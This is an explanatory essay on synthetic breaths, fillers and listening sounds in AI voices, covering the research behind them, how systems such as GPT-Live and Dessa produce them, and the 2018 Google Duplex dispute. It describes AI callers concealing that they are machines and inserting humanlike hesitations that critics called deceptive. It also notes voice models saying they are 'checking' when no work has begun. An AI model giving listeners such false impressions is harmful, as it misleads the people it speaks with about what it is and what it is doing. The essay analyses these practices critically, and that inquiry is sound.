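# Should AI voices simulate breaths, hesitations and other bodily cues of being human?

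## Breaths, fillers and listening sounds, and how machines produce them

Synthetic (computer-generated) speech sounded mechanical for decades, but recent voice assistants breathe between phrases, say "um" before an answer, laugh, and murmur "mhmm" while their users are talking. Google drew wide attention to the practice in 2018 with Duplex, a phone-booking assistant that used such sounds on calls to businesses. The potential audience is now large. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation.

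People breathe because they need air, hesitate when they have trouble finding a word, and make listening sounds to show that they are following a story. A machine has no lungs, and it may hesitate without having any difficulty. The sounds may therefore misrepresent the machine, because a listener could conclude from them that it is human, that it has a body, or that it is thinking, unsure or listening. How far each conclusion is false depends partly on where the sounds come from, which differs between systems.

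### The sounds and what causes them in people

A *paralinguistic cue* is anything in speech, other than the words, that informs the listener, such as a change of pitch, a pause, a sigh or a breath. Breathing is the most basic of these. People speak while breathing out, so they have to stop to inhale, usually between phrases. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (Dinkar, Clavel and Vasilescu, 2023), a review of research on hesitation, quotes a description of speaking as the joint timing of "respiratory, phonatory, and articulatory gestures", meaning movements of the lungs, vocal folds and mouth. An audible breath is a by-product of having a body, but its position also reflects how the speaker has divided up what comes next.

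A *filler* is a sound such as "uh", "um" or "hmm" that fills a pause. Fillers are one kind of *disfluency*, which is any break in the flow of speech. Other kinds include silent pauses, repetitions, restarts and self-corrections. *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) includes the example of a British academic who wanted to report that a man called Mallet was in favour of somebody's going, and who began, "Mallet said Mallet was uh said something about uh you know". Kirjavainen et al. (2021) put the rate of such elements at roughly two to six per 100 words of spontaneous speech.

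Fillers tend to accompany trouble in planning, and Dinkar and colleagues collect several findings that fit this. Longer utterances contain more disfluencies than short ones, and disfluencies are most frequent at the start of an utterance, where the speaker has the most left to work out. Speakers also hesitate before rare words, and among equally common words they hesitate more before those that are improbable in the context.

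A *backchannel* is a short sound such as "mhmm" or "yeah" that one person makes while another is talking. In a telephone conversation that Dinkar and colleagues reproduce, one speaker says they subscribed to several newspapers because their fiancée was out of work. The other says "Uh-huh", and the first goes on to talk about the job advertisements. By saying "Uh-huh", the listener shows that they are following and that the speaker can continue, without adding to the topic or trying to take a turn.

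A breath is evidence of a body, a filler is evidence of some effort in planning what to say, and a backchannel is evidence of attention to someone else. A synthetic version of each could mislead in a different way.

### Is "um" a symptom or a signal?

Psychologists disagree about whether "um" is involuntary, like a wince, or a signal to the listener. The psycholinguist Willem Levelt held that "uh" shows the speaker has just run into trouble and otherwise means nothing. Earlier, in 1959, Maclay and Osgood proposed that fillers are signals without being words, much as clearing one's throat can be. In their view, a speaker who falls silent risks losing the turn to speak, and uses the filler to warn others not to interrupt.

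Clark and Fox Tree argue that people communicate on two tracks at once, one for the topic and one for comments on their own speaking, such as "I mean" or "sorry". They classify "uh" and "um" as English words that belong to the second track. In their view, speakers say "uh" to announce the start of what they expect to be a minor delay, and "um" to announce a major one. Anything else a filler conveys is implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for what a speaker gets across beyond the plain meaning of the words. Someone who announces a delay in the middle of a sentence is probably looking for a word, while someone who announces one after being asked a question may be deciding what to say.

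The evidence comes mostly from transcripts. In *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*, a later reply to critics, Clark and Fox Tree report that silence followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" 28% of the time in a large collection of British conversation. The linguist Mark Liberman found rates of 74% and 49% in Switchboard, a collection of American telephone calls. Clark and Fox Tree also argue from pronunciation. A speaker who hesitates after "the" often says "thee-yuh", with the vowel of "thee". The speaker must have planned the "uh" before finishing "the", and nobody changes the vowel this way before a cough or a groan.

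O'Connell and Kowal, who examined interviews with Hillary Clinton, objected that most of her fillers had no silence after them, and that the pauses after "uh" and "um" overlapped almost entirely in length. Clark and Fox Tree answered that the filler is itself part of the delay. They also recomputed the averages from the same interviews and got 340 milliseconds of silence after "uh" and 420 after "um". The difference is statistically significant but small, and the pauses still overlap so much that a listener who hears a single "um" can predict little about the pause to come. Clark and Fox Tree have better evidence in their count of silences inside a clause, where speakers try hardest to stay fluent. Speakers marked 4% of the shortest of these silences with "um" and 21% of the longest. For "uh", the share rose only from 4% to 10%.

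Another objection is that speakers may not hesitate on purpose. Corley and Stewart (2008) saw little evidence that they do, although they accepted that listeners are highly sensitive to hesitation. In one experiment that Dinkar and colleagues describe, people who heard "um" expected the speaker to mention something new, but a cough or sniffle of the same length did not have that effect. Clark and Fox Tree point out that experiments on listeners cannot show whether speakers hesitate on purpose, because listeners can interpret an unintended symptom as easily as a deliberate message.

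Studies of speakers have produced mixed evidence on whether fillers are messages. If they are, people should produce more of them when talking to someone. Finlayson and Corley (2012), which Liberman discusses in Language Log's *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?*, found people no more disfluent in dialogue than in monologue. An earlier study by Oviatt, which Dinkar and colleagues cite, found them more disfluent in dialogue. Dinkar and colleagues think the mixed results suggest that speakers may use fillers as messages in some contexts and produce them unintentionally in others. The "thee-yuh" argument doesn't settle the question, because it shows that speakers prepare "uh" as they prepare a word, but not that they mean to inform anyone.

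The dispute matters for machines because the two accounts differ on what a synthetic "um" conveys. If "um" is a symptom, a machine that says it displays a sign of effort that people give involuntarily. If "um" announces a delay, a machine can say it truthfully as long as a delay follows. An ordinary breath can't be truthful in this way because it has no conventional meaning.

### Writing the hesitation into the text

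In many voice systems, a language model writes a reply and a text-to-speech model turns it into audio. Written replies rarely contain an "um", so a developer who wants one has to add it to the text first.

Hassan, Lison and Halvorsen (2024), in *Enhancing Naturalness in LLM-Generated Utterances through Disfluency Insertion*, trace the practice of inserting disfluencies, such as "um" and repeated words, back to a 2010 system that followed hand-written rules. A later tool inserted them at random places in the sentence. Their own method uses a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, an open-weight language model from Meta. They took about 32,500 utterances from Switchboard, made a copy of each without the disfluencies, and trained the model to turn the copy back into the original. In a simulated visit to the doctor, the model's output for the patient included "I've been um ha um having these headaches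 for for weeks", and a text-to-speech model called Bark read the result aloud.

On utterances excluded from its training data, the model reproduced about 86% of the human disfluencies. It also inserted far too many, and only about half of its disfluencies fell where the human speaker's had. Listeners judged the disfluent speech more spontaneous than fluent speech and slightly harder to understand. The model had learned where people tend to stumble, but it added each "um" to a sentence that was already complete, with no planning left to do.

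### Requesting a sound by tag or prompt

A developer can also have the language model write the hesitations as part of its reply. In *Humane Speech Synthesis through Zero-Shot Emotion and Disfluency Generation*, Chaudhury, Godbole and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to play a virtual patient for training nurses, a sad and anxious pastor with a substance-abuse disorder. In one version of the prompt, they asked for "extreme" amounts of sighing, crying and similar displays, along with some filler words and the occasional stammer. GPT-4 then included stage directions in its text, such as "sighs heavily" between asterisks.

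A program cut the text at these tags and sent the plain words to a speech model. It used a fixed audio clip for each sigh or sob and set the intensity by rating the tag's adverb on a three-step scale. The speech model produced the "um"s, and the program stretched each one and added a pause after it. For stammers on longer words, the program chose randomly between two patterns to imitate the randomness of real stammering. A nurse in training knows that the pastor is a simulation, so the sounds are part of a role-play, and the researchers wanted them to make the character convincing.

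Newer voice models generate audio directly and respond to instructions in plain language. The voice-model company Phonic publishes a *Prompting guide* for its customers, which includes a sample instruction to use disfluencies and "simulate real human speech". OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* gives developers a separate heading for backchannels, with sample wordings that range from no backchannels to "very frequent" ones. Its sample prompt for a fitness coach calls for roughly eight to twelve small reactions during half a minute of the caller's talk. Other samples call for thinking pauses, natural breaths, and "a little involuntary giggle" when a friend makes a slip of the tongue.

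### Learning the sounds from recordings

Spontaneous speech contains breaths and fillers, so a model trained on enough of it can reproduce them without anyone asking for them. *The Sound of Conversation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an early system of this type. Its developers used more than 10,000 telephone conversations, with each speaker on a separate channel. Software converted each channel into a sequence of tokens, small units of sound that serve the same purpose as pieces of words in a text model. One network processed each sequence, and a decoder turned the output back into audio. The sequences include pauses before answers, overlapping "yeah"s and intakes of breath as well as words, so a network that learns to continue them learns to produce these sounds and pauses too.

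Dessa, which the payments company Block presented in October 2026, is an extreme case of this approach. Block's *Dessa* says the company trained the model from scratch on recorded human conversation, without using text or starting from an existing model. Block argues for leaving text out because transcription loses what the words do not carry, such as sarcasm, a frustrated sigh or a voice cracking with sadness. It lists pauses and breathing among the things the model had to learn in addition to the language itself. Dessa learned that language from hundreds of times fewer words than a text model needs.

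In the clips that Block released, Dessa laughs in mid-sentence, finishes a sentence for someone who has forgotten a film's title, and gasps "oh my god" under its breath at a surprise. Block writes of the laughter, "Nobody taught it that." Croucher (2026) points out in a Newsweek analysis, *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, that Dessa is a research preview with hand-picked demonstrations. The clips show that the model can gasp and laugh at the right moment, but not how often it mistimes these sounds.

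Block's remark is true in the narrow sense that no engineer wrote a rule for laughter or marked where it belonged. But the people in the recordings laughed, and Block chose to train on those recordings with the laughter left in. Other companies train for such sounds more directly. Phonic, for example, gave its model additional training specifically so that it would say disfluencies naturally.

### GPT-Live, a voice that talks while another model works

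OpenAI released GPT-Live in July 2026 as the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode. The original voice mode used three models in sequence. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model composed the answer, and a text-to-speech model read it out. This process was slow, and the transcription could lose the user's tone of voice. The next version, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model for audio but still worked in turns. A small program called a turn detector waited for silence and estimated whether the user had finished, so the system could interrupt someone who had paused to think.

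GPT-Live is a *full-duplex* model, which means that it listens and speaks at the same time, and it has no turn detector in its audio path. Earlier full-duplex models include Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, and NVIDIA's PersonaPlex, which learns how to behave in a conversation as well as what to say. GPT-Live selects its next action many times a second. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, lists the options as talking, listening, waiting, breaking in, backchanneling or calling on a tool. When GPT-Live says "mhmm", it has selected that sound over silence while the user is still speaking.

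OpenAI has not made public how the model acquired its timing. Its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes the training data only in general terms, as material from the internet, partner organisations, users, trainers and researchers. Human raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode about 76% of the time in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. The comparison covered turn-taking, interruptions and conversational flow together, so it did not measure the contribution of the listening sounds separately.

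The design also pairs GPT-Live, a quick voice model, with a larger background model that handles harder questions. At launch, the background model was GPT-5.5. In an example from OpenAI's overview for developers, a user asks about an order, and GPT-Live passes the request to the background model, which looks it up. Meanwhile, the user can add a detail and GPT-Live can keep talking. When the result arrives, GPT-Live explains it in its own words. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), developers outside the company gained access to the same arrangement in September 2026, with a choice of background model and support for phone calls.

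*How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how OpenAI sends audio along its own fast path, so that a slow lookup can delay its own result but not the speech. The voice model can keep the conversation going for a short while, but it "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response". To shorten the wait, OpenAI loads the conversation into the background model before the user has asked anything that requires that model. For display, OpenAI's server divides overlapping talk into separate messages, and a brief "mm hmm" from the assistant need not become its own message, so a transcript may lack some of the sounds that the user heard.

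With this design, a filler can coincide with a real delay. GPT-Live speaks a short acknowledgment by default when it hands off a task. OpenAI's delegation guide explains how a developer who runs the backend can delay the acknowledgment, by 800 milliseconds in the example, and cancel it if silence would be better. But OpenAI cautions developers that when the voice tells a caller "I'm checking that", the backend may not have begun any work. The voice model says it is checking in one step and requests the work in another, and it can do either without the other.

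### Functional and decorative cues

A *functional cue* occurs because of something happening in the system, such as a processing delay. A *decorative cue* does not reflect anything happening in the system and is there only to make the voice sound natural. GPT-Live's automatic acknowledgment during a lookup is functional because it would not occur without a handoff. Hassan and colleagues' model adds an "um" to a finished sentence, which is decorative because it would remain however fast the computer ran. The two may sound equally natural, and a listener cannot tell by ear whether a cue depends on an internal event.

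OpenAI's advice to developers includes both cues that reflect what the system is doing and cues that don't. For the voice model gpt-realtime-2, OpenAI recommends "preambles", short spoken updates before a lookup or a stretch of reasoning, such as "I'll check that order now." It advises against "Hmm..." and "Let me think...", and against any preamble when the answer is ready at once. OpenAI gives a practical reason, that empty phrases make the wait seem longer, but the advice also means that the model gives a preamble only when it has work to do, and says what that work is. In its GPT-Live guide, however, OpenAI includes "little thinking pauses" in a sample prompt for a whiteboard partner, as part of a relaxed manner and regardless of what the system is doing.

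Breaths are the clearest case of a decorative sound, because computers don't need air. Backchannels are harder to classify. GPT-Live does process the user's speech continuously, and OpenAI presents its "mhmm" as a way for users to know that it is following along, so the sound has some basis. But when a developer requests eight to twelve reactions in half a minute in advance, the number of reactions reflects that instruction more than anything the caller says.

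People tend to say "um" before improbable words. A speech model trained on recordings might learn to hesitate in the same places, where its own next word is hardest to predict, and its "um" would then track something like uncertainty even though nobody designed it to. It might equally well copy only the rhythm. Block's account of Dessa contains no test that would distinguish these possibilities, and until someone runs one, it is unclear whether a learned hesitation is functional or decorative.

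Systems also differ in who chooses the sound, if anyone does. A programmer who writes insertion rules decides in advance when the voice will say "um". Hassan and colleagues decided that their system should hesitate and let a model choose where. For the virtual patient, the researchers asked for sighs, GPT-4 placed them, and the audio came from a table of clips. A developer who builds on GPT-Live sets how often the voice should murmur, or forbids murmuring, and the model picks the moment. With Dessa, nobody selected the individual laughs or breaths. Block writes that the model picks what to say and how to say it, "down to its own voice and personality". The company made the earlier decisions to train on such recordings and to present the result to the public.

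## Google Duplex and the dispute over its phone calls

On 8 May 2018, at Google's annual developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of a computer program, Google Duplex, phoning a hair salon to book a haircut and calling a restaurant. The program said "um" and "mm-hmm" in a lifelike voice, and the people who answered apparently took it for a human caller. The audience cheered, but by the next day critics were accusing Google of deceiving the people who had answered.

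Duplex was much more limited than it sounded. *Google Duplex*, the blog post that announced the system (Leviathan and Matias, 2018), explains that Google trained it separately for each kind of task and that it could not hold a general conversation. It could book tables and hair appointments and ask about holiday opening hours. Software turned the other person's speech into text, a neural network trained on anonymised phone conversations helped choose the reply, and a text-to-speech system read it out. If Duplex detected that it could not finish a task, it signalled to a human operator, who took over.

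### Three sounds in one call

In Scientific American's *Google's Duplex AI Scares Some People*, the technology columnist David Pogue quotes part of the salon call. Duplex opened with "I'm calling to book a woman's haircut for a client" and then added, "Um, I'm looking for something on May 3?" The "um" came just before the date, which the receptionist needed to look anything up. In Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex's Chatter Is Not Quite Human*, the speech researcher Timo Baumann, then at Carnegie Mellon University, described a similar moment in Google's examples. He said an "umm" in such a place gives listeners a little extra time and warns them that information is coming.

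The receptionist asked for a second to check, and Duplex answered "Mm-hmm," agreeing to wait and showing that it was still on the line. A plain "OK" would have done the same. Baumann thought Duplex lacked backchannels, the short responses that encourage a speaker to go on talking. The "mm-hmm" is only a partial exception, because it answered a request.

Duplex then asked for noon. The receptionist had nothing at noon and offered 1:15, and Duplex asked whether there was anything "between 10 A.M. and, uh, 12 P.M." From a human caller, this "uh" would suggest someone working out how late they could come. But Duplex had already asked for noon, so it is hard to see what it could have been working out. The receptionist offered ten o'clock.

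The "mm-hmm" was the most useful of the three sounds, since silence might have made the receptionist wonder whether the caller was still there. The "um" may have helped the receptionist catch the date. The "uh" only made the caller sound like a person thinking about the question.

### Google's reasons for the hesitations

Leviathan and Matias present the disfluencies as a way of making Duplex sound natural. Part of Duplex's voice came from a *concatenative* system, which builds speech by joining short stretches of sound. Duplex added a "hmm" or "uh" when it joined pieces that differed widely, presumably to make the join less noticeable. It could also insert a pause with a filler in it, to "signal in a natural way that it is still processing", as people do when they gather their thoughts. Leviathan and Matias add that conversations with disfluencies sounded "more familiar and natural" in user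 studies, but they give no figures and don't describe the participants.

Google also adjusted how quickly Duplex replied. People expect an instant reply to something simple like "hello?", so in extreme cases Duplex skipped its main neural network and used faster, rougher methods that could answer in under a tenth of a second. Google usually paired these methods with more hesitant replies, as a person might hesitate after only half understanding a question. At other times, such as when Duplex was replying to a complicated sentence, Google found that it helped to make it slower than it had to be.

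Duplex therefore mixed functional and decorative cues. Hesitant replies from the rougher methods were functional because the system was less sure of what it had heard, and fillers during real processing were functional too. The deliberate extra delay was decorative, since it imitated the time a person would need. Fillers at joins between two sounds reflected a real problem in the system, but the problem was in producing the audio rather than in deciding what to say. Baumann guessed that Duplex did not use fillers strategically and merely put them "in reasonable places".

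None of this explains why Duplex had to signal a delay with a humanlike hesitation, when it could have said "one moment, please" or played a soft tone. Google said people should be able to talk to Duplex as they would to another person, without adapting to a machine. This made the engineering harder because, according to Leviathan and Matias, people speak faster and less clearly in natural conversation than they do to machines, which causes more speech recognition errors. A receptionist who knew that the caller was a computer might have spoken more carefully and been easier to understand. Google accepted the extra errors because it wanted the call to feel comfortable.

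### Missing disclosure and added fillers

The best-known objection came from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. In a tweet that The Canary (2018) reproduces, Tufekci wrote that Google's assistant was "pretending to be human", and that Google had failed to disclose the bot and was also "adding 'ummm' and 'aaah' to deceive the human on the other end". Tufekci called both this and the cheering "horrifying". Speech Technology's *Google's Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice* reports that other critics called the fillers "deception by design". It adds that the calls lacked, among other things, a statement that the caller was a bot and an "earcon", a short identifying sound.

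Tufekci's tweet contains two complaints. The first is that nobody told the receptionist the caller was a machine. This complaint would stand even if Duplex had spoken fluently, as long as its voice could pass for a person's. An announcement at the start of the call would answer it. The second is that Google added sounds that made the machine harder to recognise. For Tufekci, these fillers made the failure to disclose worse, because they removed a clue the receptionist might have used to work it out.

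Tufekci's wording doesn't settle whether the fillers would be objectionable after an announcement, since the voice would no longer be hiding that it is a machine. Stewart Brand, a writer on technology, went further and wrote that robotic voices should always sound "synthetic", according to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral republished. A machine that had introduced itself properly could still break this rule, because the rule concerns the voice itself. Whether a sound that states nothing can deceive anyone is a separate, philosophical question.

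The Canary quoted Thomas King, of the Digital Ethics Lab at the Oxford Internet Institute, as saying that Google's experiments seemed "designed to deceive", because their main question was "can you distinguish this from a real person?" Leviathan and Matias describe no such test, and the user studies they mention were about how natural the conversations sounded. But Google did call real businesses, and a call in which the receptionist suspects nothing is close to the test King described.

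Pogue defended Duplex, arguing that people naturally fear new technology, as they once feared the car, the aeroplane and the microwave oven. Receptionists would get used to Duplex, Pogue argued, just as callers had got used to automated menus. Pogue also thought the fear of scams was overblown, since the system could not call a dentist, let alone a voter, and found the calls useful because many small businesses had no online booking. Leviathan and Matias add that Duplex could help people who are hard of hearing or don't speak the local language.

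People may object to being misled even when a call seems to do little harm. When Duplex books a haircut, the salon gains a customer, and the receptionist would probably have given a human caller the same answers. Familiarity with such systems only partly answers the objection, because receptionists may suspect that a caller is a machine but find it harder to tell as the voices become more lifelike. Baumann, who strongly supported research on conversation, still saw "clear ethical implications" in having people talk to a machine without knowing it.

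### Google adds an announcement and keeps the fillers

In its first blog post, Google had called transparency "a key part" of the service, but it promised only to make clear "the intent of the call". A receptionist can understand that someone wants a haircut without learning that the caller is software. Two days after the demonstration, Google went further, saying it was "designing this feature with disclosure built-in" (Fortune, 2018) and would make sure the system was "appropriately identified". The statement did not mention the fillers.

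Some observers doubted the recordings. The Speech Technology column presumed that Google had cut the business names for privacy, and asked whether Google had also scripted or edited the calls. The NZ Herald noted that Google had not yet demonstrated Duplex live. According to BloombergQuint's *Google's Duplex AI Robot Will Warn That Calls Are Recorded*, Google had not said whether the businesses knew they were speaking with a bot. Leviathan and Matias had described the examples as conversations between a fully automatic system and real businesses. Even if that is accurate, Google selected the recordings, so they show what Duplex could do on a good call but not how often its timing went wrong.

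That summer, Google began small tests with customers and businesses who had agreed to take part. Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along*, also by Pogue, gives the approximate new opening: "Hi, I'm the Google Assistant, calling to make a reservation for a client." In states whose laws required notice of recording, Duplex then said that the "automated call" would be recorded. Pogue thought the disclosure removed any concern about deception.

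Duplex still said "um". Scott Huffman, Google's vice president of engineering for Assistant, said the company had tried a plainly digital voice but "it didn't work". "People didn't deal well with how unnatural it sounded," he said. They hung up, and Duplex completed fewer of its tasks.

This is a practical reason for a natural voice, but weak evidence for fillers in particular. A plainly digital voice differs from Duplex's in tone, rhythm and pronunciation as well as in hesitation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the "um"s. Google would have needed to test the same lifelike voice with and without them. It is also unclear from Huffman's remarks why people hung up. They may have found the voice unpleasant or hard to follow, or they may have recognised a robocall. If they hung up because they recognised a robocall, a lifelike voice would succeed partly by keeping people from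 reacting as they would to a machine.

### Human callers and the wider release

During the summer tests, Duplex handed about one call in five to a human operator. In November, The Verge (2018) reported that Google would always make clear when the caller was an AI, but thought a human caller need only say that the call came "from Google". The Verge would have preferred more detail, even if some people hung up as a result.

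The wording of the announcement mattered more because some callers were human. A business might get one call from an operator who hesitates while looking something up, and another from a program that inserts an "uh". If the two sound alike, the business has to rely on what the caller says about itself, and either caller could accurately say it was calling "from Google".

By March 2019, Google was offering Duplex bookings across most of the United States. Fortune (2019) listed seven states where the service was unavailable, and a Google spokesperson said the company wanted to respect state and local laws. Google Assistant tried online booking partners first and phoned only if that failed, and businesses could opt out of the calls. In a 2019 report on restaurants' experience of Duplex, The Verge pointed out that most restaurants in cities where diners need reservations probably used online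 booking already. OpenTable, one such booking service, charged restaurants 25 cents per diner on its cheapest plan, and its fuller plan began at $249 a month. Restaurants only had to answer the phone to take a Duplex booking, which supports Pogue's case that it met a need, but it also meant that the staff who dealt with the machine had not chosen to use it.

### Google's automated calls in 2025 and 2026

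Duplex later completed more than a million bookings, according to Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*, and Google also used it to check business details such as opening hours. GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) explains that the first versions of Duplex needed many new examples for each line of business. By 2022, Google was using a general language model, LaMDA, on live calls, and the current system can work from a written description of the job.

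In early 2025, Google tested "Ask for Me", a feature that phoned businesses to ask about prices and availability. The Decoder reported that it still ran on Duplex and identified itself as automated at the start of each call. That November, Google introduced a similar service that calls nearby stores on a shopper's behalf to ask whether a product is in stock. Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* describes this as Duplex with "a big Gemini model upgrade", referring to Google's main family of AI models.

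Two more versions followed in 2026. In September, Oberoi's *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like* (2026) reported that Pixel 11 owners who join a preview can have Gemini make a call for them. Gemini introduces itself as an AI assistant calling on the user's behalf, and the user can follow a live transcript and take over at any point. In November, Google built Duplex into Tasks, a mode in which Gemini carries out errands. In Google's example, summarised in Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), Gemini phoned two car dealerships at once, waited on hold and booked a service appointment. It told the dealership right away that it was an AI.

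Google also publishes sample openings so that businesses can distinguish its calls from scams. One in *Help protect against fraudulent calls and texts* begins, "Hi! I'm calling from Google Maps to update your business hours." The caller then identifies itself as "an automated service" and says that Google is recording the call. This is clearer than the 2018 test wording, in which a listener who didn't know the product might have thought "the Google Assistant" was a person's job title. Google warns on the same page that some of its calls still come from a "manual operator".

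The opening announcement has therefore lasted from the 2018 tests to the current products, through several changes of model. It addresses the complaint that nobody told the receptionist, at least for people who hear the first few seconds of the call. Google made no such commitment about the fillers, so it remains free to make the caller sound as human as it likes after the announcement. Its guidance for businesses covers the announcement, the recording and how to opt out, but doesn't mention whether the voice hesitates or murmurs. GeekRadar reports that Google now uses specialist audio and timing models alongside Gemini so that the automated caller can stop talking when someone else speaks.

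## Can a sound that asserts nothing misrepresent the speaker?

Critics accused Google of deceiving receptionists with an "um". An "um" states nothing, so it can't be false the way a sentence can. But people often mislead one another without saying anything false, so philosophers have examined many similar cases.

### Lying, misleading and deceiving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives four conditions for lying in the traditional sense. A liar makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. A statement requires conventional signs, such as words, Morse code or a nod in answer to a question. Someone who fakes a smile or a limp makes no statement and so does not lie. Neither does someone who merely exclaims or says "Hello".

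A synthetic breath asserts nothing, so it is not a lie. An "um" probably isn't one either. Even if Clark and Fox Tree are right that it is a word, it is closer to an exclamation than to a statement. "Mm-hmm" is less clear. In reply to "Are you still following?" it means yes, as a nod would, so it could be a false statement.

People can also mislead with a true statement, which philosophers call a *palter*. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. The answer is true, but Mary had a date with Valentino the night before.

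A person can deceive without stating anything. In Kant's example, someone tries to catch a thief by packing a bag as though leaving for a holiday, and the thief sees the bag and draws the wrong conclusion. A person can also deceive by wearing a wedding ring while unmarried, or by faking an accent while saying only true things. The fake accent is the closest to a synthetic voice, because the words are accurate but the sound gives a false impression of the speaker.

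Under the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that one believes to be false. Deception therefore requires that someone be fooled, although a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. Some philosophers add that the deceiver must cause the belief by supplying evidence, so causing it with a drug would not count. Others also count acts that keep an existing false belief alive. Their broader definition matters for phone calls because a receptionist probably assumes from the start that the caller is human, and an AI's "um" may prevent any doubt.

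The philosopher Thomas Carson would also count people as deceivers if they cause a false belief while having no opinion about whether it is true. In the Encyclopedia's example, Michael convinces Gertrude that a bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can deceive by accident. Many think deception requires intent, and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without it. *Implicit misrepresentation* means giving a false impression about oneself without stating anything false, whether or not one means to mislead. The fake accent is an example. The company that makes or uses a synthetic voice is responsible for the impression it gives, since the voice speaks on the company's behalf.

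### Natural signs and planted evidence

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguishes two kinds of meaning. Spots mean measles in the *natural* sense, which guarantees the fact, because nobody can sensibly say that the spots meant measles but the patient didn't have measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean, in the *non-natural* sense, that the bus is full, but the conductor may be mistaken. Non-natural meaning depends on intention, because the person must intend to produce a belief in an audience, partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention.

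Grice's definition of non-natural meaning excludes hidden intentions. He imagines leaving someone's handkerchief near a murder scene so that a detective will suspect its owner. The trick works only if the detective doesn't realise that somebody planted it, and Grice denies that leaving the handkerchief there means anything in this sense.

A human breath is a natural sign of working lungs. A simulated breath can't naturally mean that the speaker has lungs, because the speaker has none, just as painted spots don't mean measles. It usually lacks non-natural meaning too, because that requires intending listeners to recognize the intention behind the sound, and a company that adds breaths to pass a voice off as human doesn't want its intention noticed. Such a breath counterfeits a natural sign, like a handkerchief planted to incriminate its owner, and has neither of the kinds of meaning Grice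 distinguished.

Other sounds are more openly deliberate. Wharton (2003), in *Natural pragmatics and natural codes*, argues that Grice overlooked cases in which people intentionally show a natural sign, and that some natural behaviours have a signalling function of their own. Someone may sigh loudly for the whole room to hear without wanting anyone to think the sigh was involuntary. Grice's own example is a deliberate frown, which conveys displeasure only if onlookers think it was meant to. A voice assistant could sigh openly in the same way, as a piece of acting.

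A useful test is whether the sound would still work if the listener knew who had added it and why. An "um" that signals a delay would, because the caller only needs to know that an answer is coming. A breath that divides a long sentence into phrases might also work, since listeners can follow the rhythm without believing that the speaker breathes. But a breath added to keep a receptionist from suspecting that the caller is a machine would stop working once the receptionist knew its purpose.

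### The argument and its premises

The case against simulated cues can be set out in five steps:

1. In human speakers, the cue is reliable evidence of some fact about the speaker.
2. Listeners rely on the cue as evidence of that fact, often without noticing.
3. The fact is false of the machine.
4. The machine's maker knows this, and adds the cue or keeps it.
5. The maker therefore gives listeners a false impression of the machine.

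A company can't answer this argument by pointing out that its voice never claimed to be human, because the argument doesn't depend on any statement. But the argument doesn't show that the company acted wrongly, since some false impressions are harmless or even kind.

One objection to the first premise is that the cue may have become a convention. A phone camera makes an artificial click, and people take it to mean that the phone has taken a picture, not that it contains a mechanical shutter. Breaths and "um"s might become conventions too as more machines produce them. Suppose that half the callers to a salon are machines and that every human caller breathes audibly. If no machine makes breathing sounds, an audible breath proves that the caller is human. If half the machines make them, a caller heard breathing is human two times out of three. If all the machines do, the sound is no evidence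 either way.

The sound would not mislead a receptionist who knew these proportions, but it would mislead one who still relied on the old ones. Listeners learn about new machines at different speeds, so the sound will mislead some until nearly all have caught up. Unlike a synthetic breath, the camera's click also signals something that really happened.

The second premise fails if nobody relies on the cue. Listeners may hear the breaths and conclude nothing from them, in which case the breaths deceive no one, whatever the maker hoped. But people can rely on a cue without consciously reasoning from it. A receptionist is unlikely to think, "This caller hesitates, so it must be a person," but the hesitation may keep them from wondering whether the caller is a machine. To find out whether the sounds have this effect, researchers have to compare what listeners believe with and without them.

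Listeners may also understand that a voice assistant's bodily sounds are simulated. Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, point out that people know social robots are mechanical artefacts and still interact with them as if they were actual agents. They explain this by treating the robot as a depiction of an agent, somewhat as an actor depicts a character. On this view, a voice assistant's sigh belongs to the character, and it no more makes listeners believe the assistant has lungs than a stage death makes a theatre audience believe the actor has died.

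This is a good answer to the charge that an assistant passes itself off as human to its own users, but a weaker one when the listener needs information from the voice. People know that a map is only a depiction, but they can still get lost if it shows a bridge that doesn't exist. Similarly, a customer who knows that an assistant is software may take its hesitation as a sign that the answer is doubtful.

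Whether the third premise holds depends on the fact in question. No voice model is human or has lungs, but a functional cue may convey something true about what the system is doing.

The fourth premise is hardest to apply when a model has learned the sound without being asked to, as Block says Dessa learned to laugh. More generally, the media scholar Simone Natale notes in *Digital media and the banalization of deception* (2024) that outsiders can rarely trace a design feature to a particular decision, and that attributing intentions to algorithms is problematic. The consumer group Public Citizen takes the simpler view, in *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023), that a system can be deceptive without having goals of its own, as long as it can systematically induce false beliefs.

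The premise requires only that the maker knows about the sound and keeps it, even if the maker didn't plan it. A company that listens to its model before release will hear the breathing, so if it leaves the breathing in, it does so knowingly. This reply is weaker if the company can't remove the sound without damaging the rest of the speech.

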